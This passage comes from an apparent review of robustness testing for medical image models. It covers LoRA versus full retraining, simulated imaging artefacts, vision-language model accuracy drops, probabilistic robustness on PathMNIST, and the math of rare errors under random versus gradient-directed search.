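Cui and colleagues conclude that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) nearly doubles the loss compared with full retraining, but under the 12 general perturbations, most of the difference comes from one model, SAM-Med2D. It lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full retraining, while MedSAM lost 0.025 and 0.021. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, which tested five models that combine images and text, favours LoRA for improving robustness. The two results are compatible if LoRA is better than no adaptation but worse than full retraining.

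Nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations for segmentation (60%) were specific to one imaging method. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that such artefacts are disproportionately harmful. However, these artefacts make up 28 of the benchmark's 40 perturbations (70%), so their share of the most damaging ones isn't clearly disproportionate. In the fully retrained models, method-specific artefacts caused larger average drops in performance than general ones on skin photographs and both glaucoma tasks, but smaller drops on brain MRI and endoscopy.

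The researchers also tested five vision-language models, three medical and two older general-purpose ones. On questions about images, Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy with unchanged images (67.0%) but lost 36.1 points under perturbation. The other models lost fewer than 8 points, and MedGemma lost only 3.1. But when MedGemma had to draw a box around a described object, a task it had been trained for with LoRA, perturbation reduced its accuracy from 65.4% to 22.3%. Captioning scores barely changed, with drops of less than 0.02 in BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference caption.

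These tests show that robustness on one task doesn't guarantee robustness on another, but the artefacts are simulated. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work that found only a weak correlation between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural changes in data, for models trained from scratch. Comparing results on the simulated artefacts with results on real faulty scans would show whether the correlation is also weak here.

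### Probabilistic robustness

Cui and colleagues report average losses over a list of perturbations. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, use a measure that is an average by definition. The probabilistic robustness of an input x with true label y is

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ),

where f gives the predicted class and the tester draws δ at random from a chosen distribution. To estimate it, the tester samples many perturbations and counts the share that leave the prediction correct. For an image that the model classifies correctly to begin with, this is the share that leave its prediction unchanged.

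The researchers tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. It is part of MedMNIST v2, a collection of small medical images.

| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brightness raised | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Brightness lowered | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

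ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of unchanged images correctly, so every change in the table reduced its accuracy considerably. Zhang and colleagues report that ResNet-50 was more accurate on unchanged images but not consistently more robust. It was more accurate than ResNet-18 under defocus and raised brightness, and the other three differences are too small to matter. Results from two similar networks on one dataset are too limited to rank the networks by robustness. Motion blur was by far the most damaging change in the table for both networks.

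*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison on everyday images, evaluated 229 models on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unchanged images. Methods aimed at probabilistic robustness kept that accuracy higher but had lower worst-case robustness. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

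### What random samples miss

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 perturbations of an image causes an error. The chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of such tests would therefore find no errors. A tester would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one.

A directed search can do far better. Take a linear score and random perturbations of a fixed length ε in d dimensions. The change in score is then approximately normal, with a standard deviation of ε/√d times the gradient's length. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 means that the decision boundary is about 3.7 standard deviations away, so the margin is

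m ≈ 3.7ε/√d.

For a 224-by-224 colour image, √d is 388 and the margin is about 1% of ε, so a step along the gradient a hundredth as long as the random perturbations would be enough to change the answer.

The gap between random and directed search narrows in a smaller set. If the score were linear in a latent code of 500 numbers, the directed step would need to be about 17% as long as the random ones. Real scores are nonlinear, and a directed search may also miss the errors if they lie in an isolated region that the gradient doesn't lead to.

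Whether such a rare error matters depends on what causes the perturbations. If they are accidents, a hospital that processes a million scans a year could expect about 100 errors, and could compare that number with the errors its radiologists make. It would also need to know how the errors are distributed, because an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every scan has a tiny risk of error, or that the model always fails on scans of the few patients with a certain metal implant.

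For this purpose, recorded variation has a clear advantage over a norm ball because radiologists can check whether the changes look like those their scanners produce. But how often each change occurs matters as much as what it looks like. A test that samples all five severity levels equally will misestimate the error rate if severe artefacts are rare in practice.

An attacker chooses perturbations deliberately, and one who can edit the image file has no reason to imitate a scanner fault. The universal pattern that Wang and colleagues used against pathology networks consisted mostly of fine detail that neither a change of stain nor a blur would produce. A set learned from ordinary variation in slides would probably not include it. Wu and colleagues accordingly regard norm balls as useful for malicious threats and learned sets as more relevant to changes such as the weather.
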